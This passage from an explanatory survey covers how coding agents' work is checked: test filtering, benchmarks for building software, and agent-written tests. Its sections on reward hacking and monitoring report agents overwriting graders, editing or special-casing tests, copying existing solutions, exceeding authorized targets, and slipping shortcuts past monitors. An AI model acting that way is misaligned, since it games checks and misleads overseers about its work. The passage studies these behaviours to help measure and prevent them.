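Training on the filtered tasks improved an internal Qwen-Turbo model's results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. The size of the improvement on Pro is hard to interpret because OpenAI estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken. The filter plausibly helps by removing both tasks that reward the wrong thing and tasks that no honest attempt can pass. The latter would otherwise use up computing time on groups of eight attempts that all fail.

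### Reward hacking through tests

Filtering can't remove every gap, and a capable agent may find the ones that remain. The Qwen Team treats reward hacking as a special case of the false positive. Ordinarily, a false positive occurs when the agent makes an honest mistake and the tests miss it. In reward hacking, the agent passes by other means, such as changing the check, fitting its code to the tests it can see, or finding someone else's solution.

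Some models learn to hack their scoring during training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, models could overwrite the program that scored them. Two of the eight models learned to do so, and their real performance stopped improving. The researchers also trained six models on records of another model's work, only 1.2% of which contained hacking, before starting reinforcement learning. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In a different study, the small model Phi-4-mini ended up hacking in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

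*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested whether giving a model good values beforehand would prevent it from learning to hack. Versions of gpt-oss-20b first received "character training", using either assigned rules or an approach grounded in values. They still learned to hack when they were then trained in coding environments that allowed it.

Measuring how often agents do this is difficult on ordinary tasks, because an agent that passes may have solved the task honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests so that an agent can pass only by going against the task description. For the date library, this might mean changing the expected answer in `test_day_first` from 3 April to 4 April. The benchmark includes 349 pairs of such tasks made from SWE-bench Verified. One version of each task changes a single expected answer. The other keeps the original answer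 and adds a second one that contradicts it.

The agents could see and edit the tests. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with conflicting tests. o3 passed 49% of the tasks with conflicting tests, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of short, single-function problems with one changed answer.

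These models are now old, and the newer figures come from different sets of tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on impossible coding problems from April 2026:

| Model | No special instruction | Instruction not to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of any Anthropic model up to then, but it still hacked more than a third of the problems when nobody told it not to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a sharper fall on a related measure. On difficult or impossible cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time when run without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That test measured whether an agent stays within its permissions, so it doesn't show how Astra would treat a contradictory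 test suite.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 91.16% under a standard setup to 82.03% under a stricter one. Cursor concluded that reward hacking was far more common in newer, more sophisticated models, though the gaps between setups were generally smaller for GPT models. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) studied 20 hard tasks and found that nearly every model tested looked for an existing answer, mostly on the hardest tasks, even though the environment contained none.

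These results can all be true because Cursor examined access to known fixes, while Anthropic used problems that had no honest solution. An agent could become less willing to satisfy a test it knows is wrong but still look up a correct solution when it can.

### Hidden tests and protected checks

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell almost to zero. The agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks, because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes.

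Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their honest performance. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests, but it didn't stop agents from writing code that treated the tested cases specially. Letting agents report a faulty task and stop reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting tests from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

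Instructions also affected how often models cheated, though less on the more realistic SWE-bench tasks. On short problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when told to pass all the tests and 1% of the time when told to stop if the tests were flawed. On SWE-bench, a similar change in wording lowered its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

Hidden tests are less of a safeguard in training than in a single evaluation. The agent never sees the tests, but over many attempts its rewards carry information about what they check. If no test includes a date with hyphens, code that handles hyphens earns no extra reward.

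Hidden tests are also a poor way to detect hacking after it happens. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared extra hidden tests with a judge model and checked both against human review. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little. A solution the agent copied will normally pass hidden tests too, because it is correct.

Protecting graders from exploits seems to have little downside. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which securing the graders cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the share of tasks that agents solved.

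### Monitoring the attempts

Tests check only the final code, not how the agent arrived at it, so the Qwen Team examined the full record of Qwen-Turbo's attempts in an environment it had already secured. About 60% of all attempts passed. The agent interfered with the grading program in 8% of attempts, and 41% of those passed. It retrieved an existing solution in 4% of attempts, and 72% of those passed. The low pass rate for attempts with interference suggests that securing the environment had worked, although agents may also interfere mainly when they are stuck on a task they would fail anyway.

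The team then added a monitor to the training. It records each attempt's commands, network use and edits, compares them with a list of suspicious patterns, and reduces the reward when it finds a match. Periodically, a reviewing agent reads a sample of recent attempts, focusing on those that passed or set off the monitor, and adds any new shortcuts it finds to the list.

The next table compares training with and without the monitor. An attempt that passes the tests counts as a "clean" pass if it doesn't set off the monitor and a shortcut pass if it does.

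| Benchmark | Clean, no monitor | Clean, with monitor | Shortcut, no monitor | Shortcut, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% | 64.98% | 41.35% | 0.70% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% | 66.33% | 23.76% | 0.84% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% | 50.27% | 20.61% | 0.13% |
| Average | 40.22% | 60.53% | 28.57% | 0.56% |

Counting both clean and shortcut passes, the agent's average pass rate was 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it, so a leaderboard based on tests alone would have ranked the unmonitored agent higher. In the unmonitored run, clean passes fell sharply late in training even when the overall pass rate held up.

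The figures show that the monitored agent could pass many tests without the shortcuts on the list. But the rise of 20 points in clean passes may overstate how much the agent's ability improved, because the unmonitored agent might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't taken a shortcut, and those attempts count as failures.

The monitor that penalized shortcuts during training also determines what counts as clean. An agent that learned a shortcut missing from the list would avoid the penalty and appear in the table as a clean success. A clean pass can also be wrong because the tests may have missed an ordinary mistake.

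Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that a monitor may miss shortcuts. They asked two Claude models to read records of attempts in which an agent had certainly cheated. The models caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where an agent could explain away a wrong change as "backward compatibility". The Qwen Team's monitor looks for more specific actions, such as opening the original pull request, so it may miss fewer shortcuts. People could estimate how many it misses by reading a random sample of the passing attempts it did not flag.

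## Why are new projects without tests hard to check?

The date bug comes with almost everything a test needs, but the expense app comes with only a one-paragraph description. Anyone writing hidden tests for the app before an agent built it would have trouble meeting most of the seven conditions, starting with a stated behaviour. The couple want to log in and see the month's total, but they haven't said whether they split shared expenses evenly or in proportion to income, whether one may see the other's private spending, or which month a refund belongs to.

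The app also has no interface for a test to call. The author would have to invent one:

```python
def test_shared_expense():
    app.add_expense(payer="Ana", amount="10.01", shared=True)
    assert app.balance("Ben") == "-5.01"
```

This test passes only if the app has a Python function called `add_expense`, takes amounts as text, lets users leave out the category, shows a debt as a negative balance and charges the odd cent to Ben. An agent might write the app in JavaScript, count in whole cents and charge the odd cent to whoever paid. The couple could be happy with that app, but the test would crash on its first line.

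Agents make such choices differently. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), nine models rebuilt existing programs in any language they liked. They used the original's language in exactly half of the 1,800 runs and Python in 36%, although none of the originals were written in Python. A test that works through a web browser doesn't depend on function names, but it still has to find the button for adding an expense, which one agent might label "Add" and another might mark with a plus sign.

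The app has no earlier version to supply the expected results, so the couple has to provide them. It is also hard to tell whether the tests are any good. For a pull request, a pipeline can run each test on the old code and on the maintainers' fix. Here the old code is an empty folder, where every test fails, even one that only checks whether the home page loads. There is also no accepted version to show that a correct app would pass the tests.

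An established project also has tests for behaviour that the issue doesn't mention. For example, Django's full test suite caught a patch that made older sessions unreadable. The expense app has no old sessions to break, which makes the first version easier, but it has no record of what its users rely on.

The remaining conditions take work but are easier to meet. An agent can deliver a container that starts the app, and a grader can set the clock to a fixed date and keep the tests out of the agent's folder.

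### How many expected results?

Suppose each expense has ten on/off options, such as shared, refunded, repeated every month or paid in a foreign currency. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A computer could try them all in minutes, but each test needs a correct balance to compare with. If a person took one minute to work out each balance, all of them would take about 17 hours.

Testers usually try only some of the combinations. With ten on/off options, six well-chosen combinations cover all four settings of every pair. These tests could miss a fault that depends on three options at once, and somebody still has to supply the correct balance for each of the six. Some balances may take much longer than a minute to work out, because the couple have probably never discussed what happens when a foreign shop refunds a shared monthly subscription.

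The same arithmetic applies to the decisions that the couple left open. Ten yes-or-no decisions allow 1,024 different apps, all of which satisfy the request. If the agent has a 90% chance of making each decision the way the tests' author did, independently of the others, it matches all ten with probability

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

Tests that depended on all ten decisions would therefore reject about 65% of otherwise correct apps. The author could leave those decisions untested, but then the tests would miss some of the rules for who owes whom, which may be what the couple care about most.

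### Benchmarks that rebuild existing software

Benchmarks for building software from scratch mostly avoid this problem by using programs that already exist. Their designers hide the original program, have an agent rebuild it, and use the original to decide what is correct. The benchmarks differ in how much of the original the agent can see.

Commit0, an early example from 2024, keeps the most of the original project. According to Yang, Lieret and colleagues, it consists of 54 Python libraries with the contents of every function and class erased. The agent fills them in and can run tests as it works. Its score is the share of the library's own tests that pass. The agent doesn't have to decide which functions the library should have, because they are already declared. In the date library, for example, it would find an empty `parse_date(text, day_first=False)`.

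*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) replaces this skeleton with a document containing the same information. The agent starts with an empty folder and a specification for one of 104 Python libraries, and the benchmark runs the original project's tests on the result. To write each specification, annotators ran a program that listed every function and class in the original, then described what each had to do. They had to include everything the tests used, or the task would have been impossible. The specifications average about 18,800 tokens, so they leave the agent few of the decisions that were open in the expense app.

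*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes RepoFactory, an automatic system that produced 10,159 training tasks of this kind. It checks that each specification includes the names that the tests import. The tests are then used to select a large model's good attempts, and a smaller model is trained to imitate them. This training raised the smaller model's score on NL2Repo-Bench from 23.8% to 46.4%, so tests taken from old projects can help an agent learn to build whole libraries. But RepoFactory excludes projects that need a graphical interface, outside services or internet access, so it would exclude a web app for a phone even if the app already existed and had tests.

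In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a working program without its source code or a list of its internal functions. The agent gets the documentation and can run the program, but cannot read the program file. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. To make the hidden tests, another agent ran each original program on many inputs and recorded the results, which produced 248,853 tests. The tests compare only what the programs do, so the rebuilt version can use any language and design.

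If the agent is unsure what an option should do, it can run the original to find out. Yang, Lieret and colleagues compare this to a developer asking a product manager. For the expense app, the couple fill that role, and they may not yet know what they want a feature to do.

The original programs also have accidental behaviour that nobody would ask for, such as crash messages. Egashira and colleagues had to drop these messages from TestSuiteBench, which reuses the programs. ProgramBench also doesn't measure speed or memory use, so an agent could pass with a program far slower than the original.

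Another drawback of using existing software in a benchmark is that agents can look it up. When Yang, Lieret and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat, a panel of judge models flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 36% of the tasks, mostly for finding the source code. The normal benchmark therefore blocks the internet. Truly new software has no solution online to copy.

*RepoZero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes copying harder by changing the programming language. An agent rebuilds part of a Python project in JavaScript, or part of a C or C++ project in Rust, and the new code's outputs must match the original's character for character. The agent receives a description of the functions and four example tests. Zhang and colleagues ran each hidden test 20 times on the original and discarded any whose output varied, for example because it included a time or a memory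 address. This makes the results easy to compare, but it rules out a good deal of ordinary software. An expense app that showed the current date or created a random code for each login would need changes before anyone could test it this way.

### Writing new acceptance tests

*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to how a client might order new software. The agent gets a product description and an "Interface Contract", which fixes the names and formats the tests use. The agent chooses the rest of the design and must deliver a complete project, including anything that has to be built before the software can run. One of the 17 tasks is a reader for TOML, a format for settings files. The contract names the function and lets its caller choose how to represent decimal numbers. A hidden test checks that the function reads 0.1 as exactly 0.1, without the small rounding error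 that computers usually introduce.

Language models drafted the descriptions and tests from existing projects. Yang, Shi and colleagues ran the tests on a version of the original program adapted to the contract, to show that an agent could pass them. They also ran the tests on versions with planted defects or forbidden shortcuts, all of which had to fail. These two checks replace the before-and-after runs of a pull request. The second shows only that the tests catch the wrong versions somebody thought to try. Both need a working program to start from, so for the expense app, someone would have to write a correct version first.

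In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) address incomplete requests. They remove some details from a detailed description of an existing project and give the agent what is left. The agent can ask a simulated user about the missing details. The user may answer only from prepared records, so it can't invent new requirements. Peng and colleagues chose this method because a request that was vague from the start might have no definite correct answer, and an agent could then fail because of a flaw in the task.

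Across 480 tasks in 12 programming languages, agents performed worse when details were missing, and asking questions recovered only part of the loss. Agents usually reproduced the behaviour they could see but struggled with hidden requirements and unusual cases. A conversation with the couple would be even less orderly, because they might not decide how to handle the odd cent until the agent asks, and they might change their minds after using the app.

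### Current scores

The best NL2Repo-Bench score here comes from *From Repositories to Training Environments*, and the second ProgramBench row comes from Egashira and colleagues. The other results come from the benchmarks' own papers.

| Benchmark | What the score measures | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo-Bench | Average share of tests passed | 75.3%, Claude Opus 5 (November 2026) |
| ProgramBench | Programs that pass every test | 0%, all nine models (May 2026) |
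| 165 ProgramBench programs, with detailed written specifications | Average share of tests passed | 92.7%, GPT-6 Astra (October 2026) |
| RepoZero, Python to JavaScript | Samples with identical outputs | 51.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the OpenHands harness (May 2026) |
| RepoZero, C or C++ to Rust | Samples with identical outputs | 44.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the OpenHands harness (May 2026) |
| Zero2Repo | Projects that pass every test | 15 of 17, GPT-6 Astra with the Codex harness (October 2026) |

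Newer models have since overtaken those in the May results. The 0% on ProgramBench also sounds worse than it was, since Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

All-or-nothing scoring makes a large difference on whole projects. In Zero2Repo, of the 121 submissions that failed at least one test, 95 passed at least 90% of their tests. Claude Opus 5.5 failed one task after passing 387 of its 388 tests. That failure would barely lower an average score, but a single failed test can mean that an important feature is broken.

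The number of tasks solved also varied with the harness. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks with Codex and 12 with another harness, OpenCode, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 with OpenCode and 11 with Claude Code. Yang, Shi and colleagues counted one run per task, so some of these differences may be chance.

The first 11 tasks also come from well-known projects that the models had very likely seen in training. Changing the projects' names makes them harder to recognise, but a model may still use what it learned in training about how such programs work. The scores are good evidence that agents can now build substantial software to a detailed specification, but weaker evidence that they can decide the details of a program nobody has built before.

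### A compiler and a port

Some of the largest projects that agents have built could also be checked against existing references. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. They wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust at a cost of about $20,000, and the result could compile the Linux kernel. C already had a published standard, large collections of tests and an established compiler, GCC, to check the new compiler against.

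Carlini used GCC as an oracle when the agents got stuck on the kernel. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel failed to work, the fault was in that selection, and the agents could narrow it down. This helped them produce a compiler that gave correct results, but its output ran less efficiently than GCC's even when GCC had all its optimisations switched off.

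Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The project had about 535,000 lines, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. The old version still worked, so anyone unsure what the new one should do could run the same input through both. Since Bun runs JavaScript, its tests can be JavaScript programs, which work the same way whichever language Bun is written in.

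Egashira and colleagues point out that agents rebuilding software can rely on existing tests and implementations, while agents building new software start with only a description. The size of the compiler and of Bun is therefore poor evidence that an agent could build an equally large new program and know it was correct.

### Is checking easier than producing?

In the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), AI researcher Jason Wei makes the usual argument that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a few seconds to check. A team of engineers needs a long time to write the code behind Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site is working. Wei also mentions exceptions, such as an essay that takes longer to fact-check than to write, and notes that an answer key or a good set of tests can make checking easier.

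The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* argues that better models and harnesses have made complicated solutions easy for coding agents to generate, and that checking them reliably has become the harder problem. The team considers long tasks with open-ended specifications especially difficult to check, because tests written in advance can't cover everything the user might want. It calls building a faithful verifier for such tasks an open problem.

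Much of the disagreement comes from treating two costs as one. Let $F$ be the cost of making a verifier, $c$ the cost of running it once, and $n$ the number of attempts it checks. The cost of checking each attempt is then

$$\frac{F}{n} + c.$$

A sudoku's rules are already fixed, so $F$ is close to zero. Writing the tests for the date bug took some work, but the maintainers have already done it, and a training run can reuse the tests on thousands of attempts. Wei's view holds up well in both cases.

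Zero2Repo allows a rough comparison between the time needed to build a whole project and the time needed to prepare its tests. GPT-6 Astra worked through the 17 tasks in 4 hours 13 minutes for $80.57, or about 15 minutes and $4.74 per task. Yang, Shi and colleagues spent one to two hours inspecting each task before releasing it, even though models had drafted the tests and a working original existed. For a single attempt, a person therefore spent about four to eight times as long on inspection as the model spent producing the software. But the benchmark covers 306 runs, so the inspection took only three to seven minutes per run.

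The expense app is at the high-effort end because the couple need only one app, so $n$ is small. They could try the app themselves instead of making a verifier, as in Wei's Instagram example. They could reject an app in seconds if the login page didn't load, but checking that the balance stays right after months of refunds and odd cents would take much longer, and they would have to check again after every change. If each round of checking took 20 minutes and a test suite took ten hours to make, the suite would save time only after 30 rounds, ignoring the time needed to run and update it.

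Egashira and colleagues offer some support for the Qwen Team's view. Given the same specifications, GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that passed 92.7% of the reference tests, but its test suites caught only 50.1% of planted faults. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show exactly how much harder testing is, but they suggest that an agent can be good at building a program and much less good at building a verifier for it, even when someone else has specified in detail what the program should do.

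For the expense app, working out those details would be part of $F$. Somebody has to decide who owes the odd cent before a test can check it, but an agent can finish the app by guessing. Producing the app looks easy partly because the agent can skip that decision. The couple may have to make it later, when they disagree about whether the balance is right.

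## Can the agent write the missing tests itself?

An agent that can write the expense app can also write tests for it. Those tests are often useful because they can catch a page that crashes or a monthly total that leaves out an expense. They help much less when the agent has misread the request, because it may put the same misreading into both the code and the tests.

Suppose Ana pays €80 for a chair and marks it as shared, so Ben owes her €40. She later returns the chair, gets her €80 back and enters the refund. Ben should then owe nothing. But the agent has assumed that a refund belongs to whoever receives it, and it writes this:

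```python
def owed_by_ben(expenses):
    return sum(e.amount / 2 for e in expenses if e.shared and not e.refund)

def test_refund():
    bought = Expense(amount=80, shared=True, refund=False)
    returned = Expense(amount=80, shared=True, refund=True)
    assert owed_by_ben([bought, returned]) == 40
```

The test passes even though Ben still owes €40 for a chair that neither of them has. If the agent added ten more refund tests based on the same assumption, they would all pass too.

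A rough calculation shows how much a second author could help. Suppose a decision has two possible answers, and anyone writing code or tests picks the wrong one 10% of the time. If the agent writes both and relies on the same reading, the code is wrong and still passes 10% of the time. If someone else writes the tests and makes mistakes independently, this happens only 1% of the time. The code and the test then disagree 18% of the time, and half of those disagreements are false alarms, where the test is wrong.

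### How often do models repeat a mistake in their tests?

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how well tests written by models detect faults in short Python programs. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write programs, and kept the wrong ones that passed at least half of the benchmark's tests. The models then wrote tests. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the wrong program and passed on a correct one.

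When a model wrote a faulty program and then wrote tests in the same conversation, the tests detected about 14% of the faults. When it wrote tests in a fresh conversation from the task description alone, they detected about 25%. Adding the description when the model could already see the faulty code raised detection by only 1.9 percentage points, so the models seem to have relied mostly on the code once they could see it.

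Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their tests didn't remove the effect. With the checking step, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 and still detected fewer faults than it did from the description alone. Tests written with the code in view often ran the faulty behaviour at least as frequently as the other tests. They probably detected fewer faults because their expected answers were wrong, as in `test_refund`, although Konstantinou and colleagues didn't check the answers directly.

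The models were mostly small and cheap, and the faults were deliberately hard, so the exact rates may not apply to a current agent. Even when written in a fresh conversation, the tests missed three quarters of the faults. Some of those faults appear only with unusual inputs, but a model can also misread the same description both times it reads it.

An agent may try to catch bad tests by running them on trial solutions, but those solutions can repeat the tests' mistake. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines 16 verifiers in which agents had included a requirement that the task didn't justify. For eight of them, the agents had tried the verifier only on solutions that met that requirement. In a Django task, none of the agent's trial patches edited `__init__.py`, so the trials couldn't show that the verifier would reject a good patch that did.

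### Agreement as evidence

An early method used agreement between programs and tests to pick the best program. In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had a model write 100 programs and up to 500 tests for each HumanEval problem. They grouped programs that passed exactly the same tests, and scored each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they passed. Picking a program from the top group raised the share of problems solved from 47.0% to 65.8%.

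In one problem, programs had to check whether every number in a list is below a threshold. A group of 30 programs wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold and passed 226 tests. The 61 correct programs passed only 218, so at least eight tests must have been wrong. Counting tests alone would have favoured the wrong group, but multiplying the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they passed gave the correct group 13,298 points and the wrong one 6,780.

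The method assumes that wrong programs rarely agree with each other by chance. That assumption fails when the description is easy to misread in one particular way. Another problem called for the sum of the first and last values in a list. Four programs added up the whole list and three added just the two values, and the method ranked the group of four first. On 53 of the 164 problems, one of the weaker models wrote a correct program but the method didn't rank it first. Chen and colleagues blamed about 80% of these cases on the model's failure to understand the description.

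Researchers still use the idea. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) applies it to the tests, discarding those that don't fit the agreement between programs and tests. This can remove an isolated mistake, but it won't reliably remove a misreading that most of the programs share.

### Writing tests from a detailed specification

In TestSuiteBench, Egashira and colleagues gave agents detailed specifications that left much less room for misreading. The agents wrote complete test suites for 165 command-line programs from these specifications alone. To measure the suites' quality, the team made 12,130 mutants of the programs, an average of 74 per program.

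Unlike the small mechanical changes of ordinary mutation tools, each of these mutants breaks one requirement in the specification:

1. The team links each section of the specification to the reference tests that check it, and selects up to six target tests per section.
2. For each target test, a coding agent changes the working program so that it breaks the requirement and fails the test.
3. The team keeps the best three mutants per section, and an agent narrows the faults so that fewer other tests fail.
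4. The team runs all the reference tests again. It drops a mutant if the target test passes or if more than 20% of the other tests fail.

The narrowing raised the share of mutants detected by exactly one reference test from 32.4% to 73.0%. A typical reference suite has 679 test functions, so most of these mutants are easy to miss.

A mutant can be too narrow to be fair. One early mutant of hostctl, a program that manages web addresses on a computer, failed only when three addresses had exactly the names used in the target test, which nobody writing tests from the specification could have guessed. The team therefore told the agent to change the program's logic, and the new mutant kept only the first of three addresses, whatever their names.

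The agents were told that their tests would be scored on catching mutants. A test counted only if it passed on the original program in three runs, because a test that always fails would otherwise be credited with catching every mutant. Each model also wrote its own version of every program from the same specification, and these versions were scored with the reference tests.

| Model | Mutants caught | Valid tests | Reference tests its own program passed | Cost of tests per program |
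|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

Nearly all of the best agent's tests checked for the right result, but its suites missed 44.5% of the mutants. So when the specification is detailed, the main problem is missing or weak tests rather than wrong ones.

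A mutant of ast-grep, a code search tool, shows how this happens. According to the specification, the `run` command accepts several files, but the mutant ignores the second one, `b.js`. Claude Opus 5 caught the bug by testing the command with two files, while GPT-5.6 Sol missed it because it tested with only one.

Some tests try the right input but check too little of the output. ast-grep can generate a script that lets a shell autocomplete ast-grep's commands, in the format of whichever shell the user names. One mutant generated the Zsh script when the user asked for Elvish. Opus's test requested the Elvish script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands, so the Zsh script passed.

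Egashira and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the working program, so it could check any answer it was unsure of. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of mutants caught hardly changed, from 37.7% to 38.1%. The agent can run the working program to see what happens with two files, but only if it thinks to try that case.

Suite size explains part of the gap between the models. Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain, while Opus wrote only 9% fewer. Opus still missed almost half of the mutants, so it must often have chosen the wrong cases or checked them too loosely.

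Sol's score depends heavily on the specification. When the team replaced its own specification with the official documentation for 30 extensively documented programs, the score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. Sol wrote 2,274 tests instead of 3,789, and the share of valid tests fell from 86.7% to 75.4%. The couple's one paragraph is far shorter than any of this documentation.

### What would a score of 55% mean for a new program?

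Suppose the finished expense app has three faults, and the agent's tests catch each one with probability 0.55. If the three outcomes are independent, the tests catch all of them with probability

$$0.55^3 \approx 0.17.$$

The tests therefore miss at least one fault about 83% of the time. At the 4% detection rate found with ordinary documentation, they would miss all three faults 88% of the time.

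The faults in a real app probably aren't independent. A suite that never tests refunds will miss every fault there, while a thorough one may catch them all. At the extreme, if the tests catch either everything or nothing, they would catch all three faults 55% of the time. The calculation also assumes that real faults are as hard to find as the mutants. Many are easier to find, because a careless mistake often breaks more than one test. But an agent that forgets about a second file while writing the code may also forget it while writing the tests. TestSuiteBench doesn't measure that, because its mutants come from someone else's program.

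TestSuiteBench is also limited to command-line programs in Rust, Go, C and C++, which are easier to test than a web app with two users and a database. Its mutants cover only a sample of the requirements, and each has a single artificial fault. Bugs in the original programs count as correct behaviour unless somebody noticed and removed them.

### Giving the tester more information

The fall in Sol's score with ordinary documentation suggests that a better description should lead to better tests. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, tested this on eight small functions. Two Claude models wrote 48 drafts from short requests that left out some of the rules, and 30 drafts were faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests for them with different amounts of help:

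| What the tester received | Faulty drafts caught |
|---|---|
| The request | 0 of 30 |
| The request, with an instruction to plan the tests first | 2 of 30 |
| The request, with twice as many tests allowed | 3 of 30 |
| The request, with an instruction to test edge cases | 18 of 30 |
| The missing rules as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| The missing rules as a list, with one test per rule | 30 of 30 |

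The extra information mattered far more than its layout or the number of tests. It also reduced false alarms. On three trickier functions, testers who had only the request and the instruction to try edge cases guessed at unstated rules and rejected correct code in 33% of checks, compared with 0% for testers who had the rules.

These tasks favour the method, because Haeri and Ghelichi chose functions with easily forgotten rules and then gave those rules to the tester. When they left the rules about invalid input out of the specification for five of the tasks, the tests caught 6 faults instead of 30. When they added a wrong rule that matched the bug, the tests still caught all 30, but 15 of 87 tests expected the wrong behaviour. The three faults that the paragraph version missed were all in a function for splitting money. For the expense app, the couple would have to supply a rule such as "a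 refund cancels the debt from the original purchase", because only they know whether it is right.

Writing the tests before the code keeps them from copying the code's mistakes, but it doesn't add information. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), the agent writes tests first and can later revise either the tests or the code if they disagree. It needs this option because some of its tests will be wrong, and a wrong expectation can otherwise misdirect the repair, as *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) points out. But the agent may also change a correct test to match faulty code, which Haeri and Ghelichi saw in a similar system. That system produced correct code 72% of the time, no better than the simple instruction to test edge cases.

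### Writing a contract first

An agent can also write down the rules before writing the tests. Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, tried this on 90 bugs from Google's software. Their agent first read the code, its comments and its uses elsewhere. For each function, it then wrote a contract in structured but ordinary English, stating what must be true before the function runs, what must be true afterwards, and which tests would check this. A contract for `owed_by_ben` might include the line "after a full refund, the balance returns to what it was before the purchase". The agent then wrote the tests it had suggested.

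A second agent, also using Gemini 3 Flash, wrote tests directly. Both agents worked on the corrected code with its old tests removed. Tufano and colleagues then ran the new tests on the version that still had the bug.

| Suites written per bug | Direct | Contract first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.9% | 41.1% |
| 3 | 49.4% | 56.6% |
| 5 | 53.4% | 63.2% |

Each figure is the share of bugs that at least one of the suites caught. The difference could easily be due to chance with a single suite, but it is statistically significant with five. With five suites, the contract-first agent caught 12 bugs that the other agent missed, and missed three that the other caught.

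Writing contracts used 38% more tokens, but this seems worthwhile because three contract-first suites used fewer tokens in total than five direct ones and caught slightly more bugs. Most of the gain depends on whether the contract covers the behaviour the bug broke. The tests caught the bug in 54.9% of runs when it did, compared with 19.4% when it didn't. Some of that difference may arise because some bugs are easier both to describe and to catch. Even with a relevant contract, the agent often used inputs that were too simple or skipped a scenario, much as Sol did with the second file.

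Both agents could read the corrected code, so the results are hard to apply to a new project. An agent that reads the faulty `owed_by_ben` could easily write "refunds do not affect the balance" in its contract and then test for that. A contract still has an advantage, because Ana and Ben could read that sentence and object to it, whereas they probably wouldn't read the test.

### More effort and more models

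Letting a model reason for longer also helps. In TestSuiteBench, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 31.3% of mutants at its low reasoning setting and 46.5% at its highest, while the cost per program rose from $0.45 to $2.40. GPT-6 Astra caught slightly more, 50.1%, at a price similar to Sol's highest setting.

Combining suites from different models helped only a little. Claude Opus 5's suites caught 54% of all the mutants, and adding those by Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised this to 59%. If the three models had missed mutants independently, together they would have caught about 82%. The models may miss similar bugs, or some mutants may be hard for any tester to catch. Either way, a second model is a much less independent check than was assumed in the arithmetic about the two authors.

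A stronger model's tests can still help a weaker one. In *CodeT*, using the best model's tests to choose among programs written by four other models improved results by 1.8 to 15.9 percentage points.

### Training models to write tests

A reward for writing tests has to favour tests that reject wrong programs as well as accept correct ones, because a test that accepts every program is useless. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a reward in a method called CURE. One model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem, and the system runs every program on every test. Trusted tests that come with the problem show which programs are correct.

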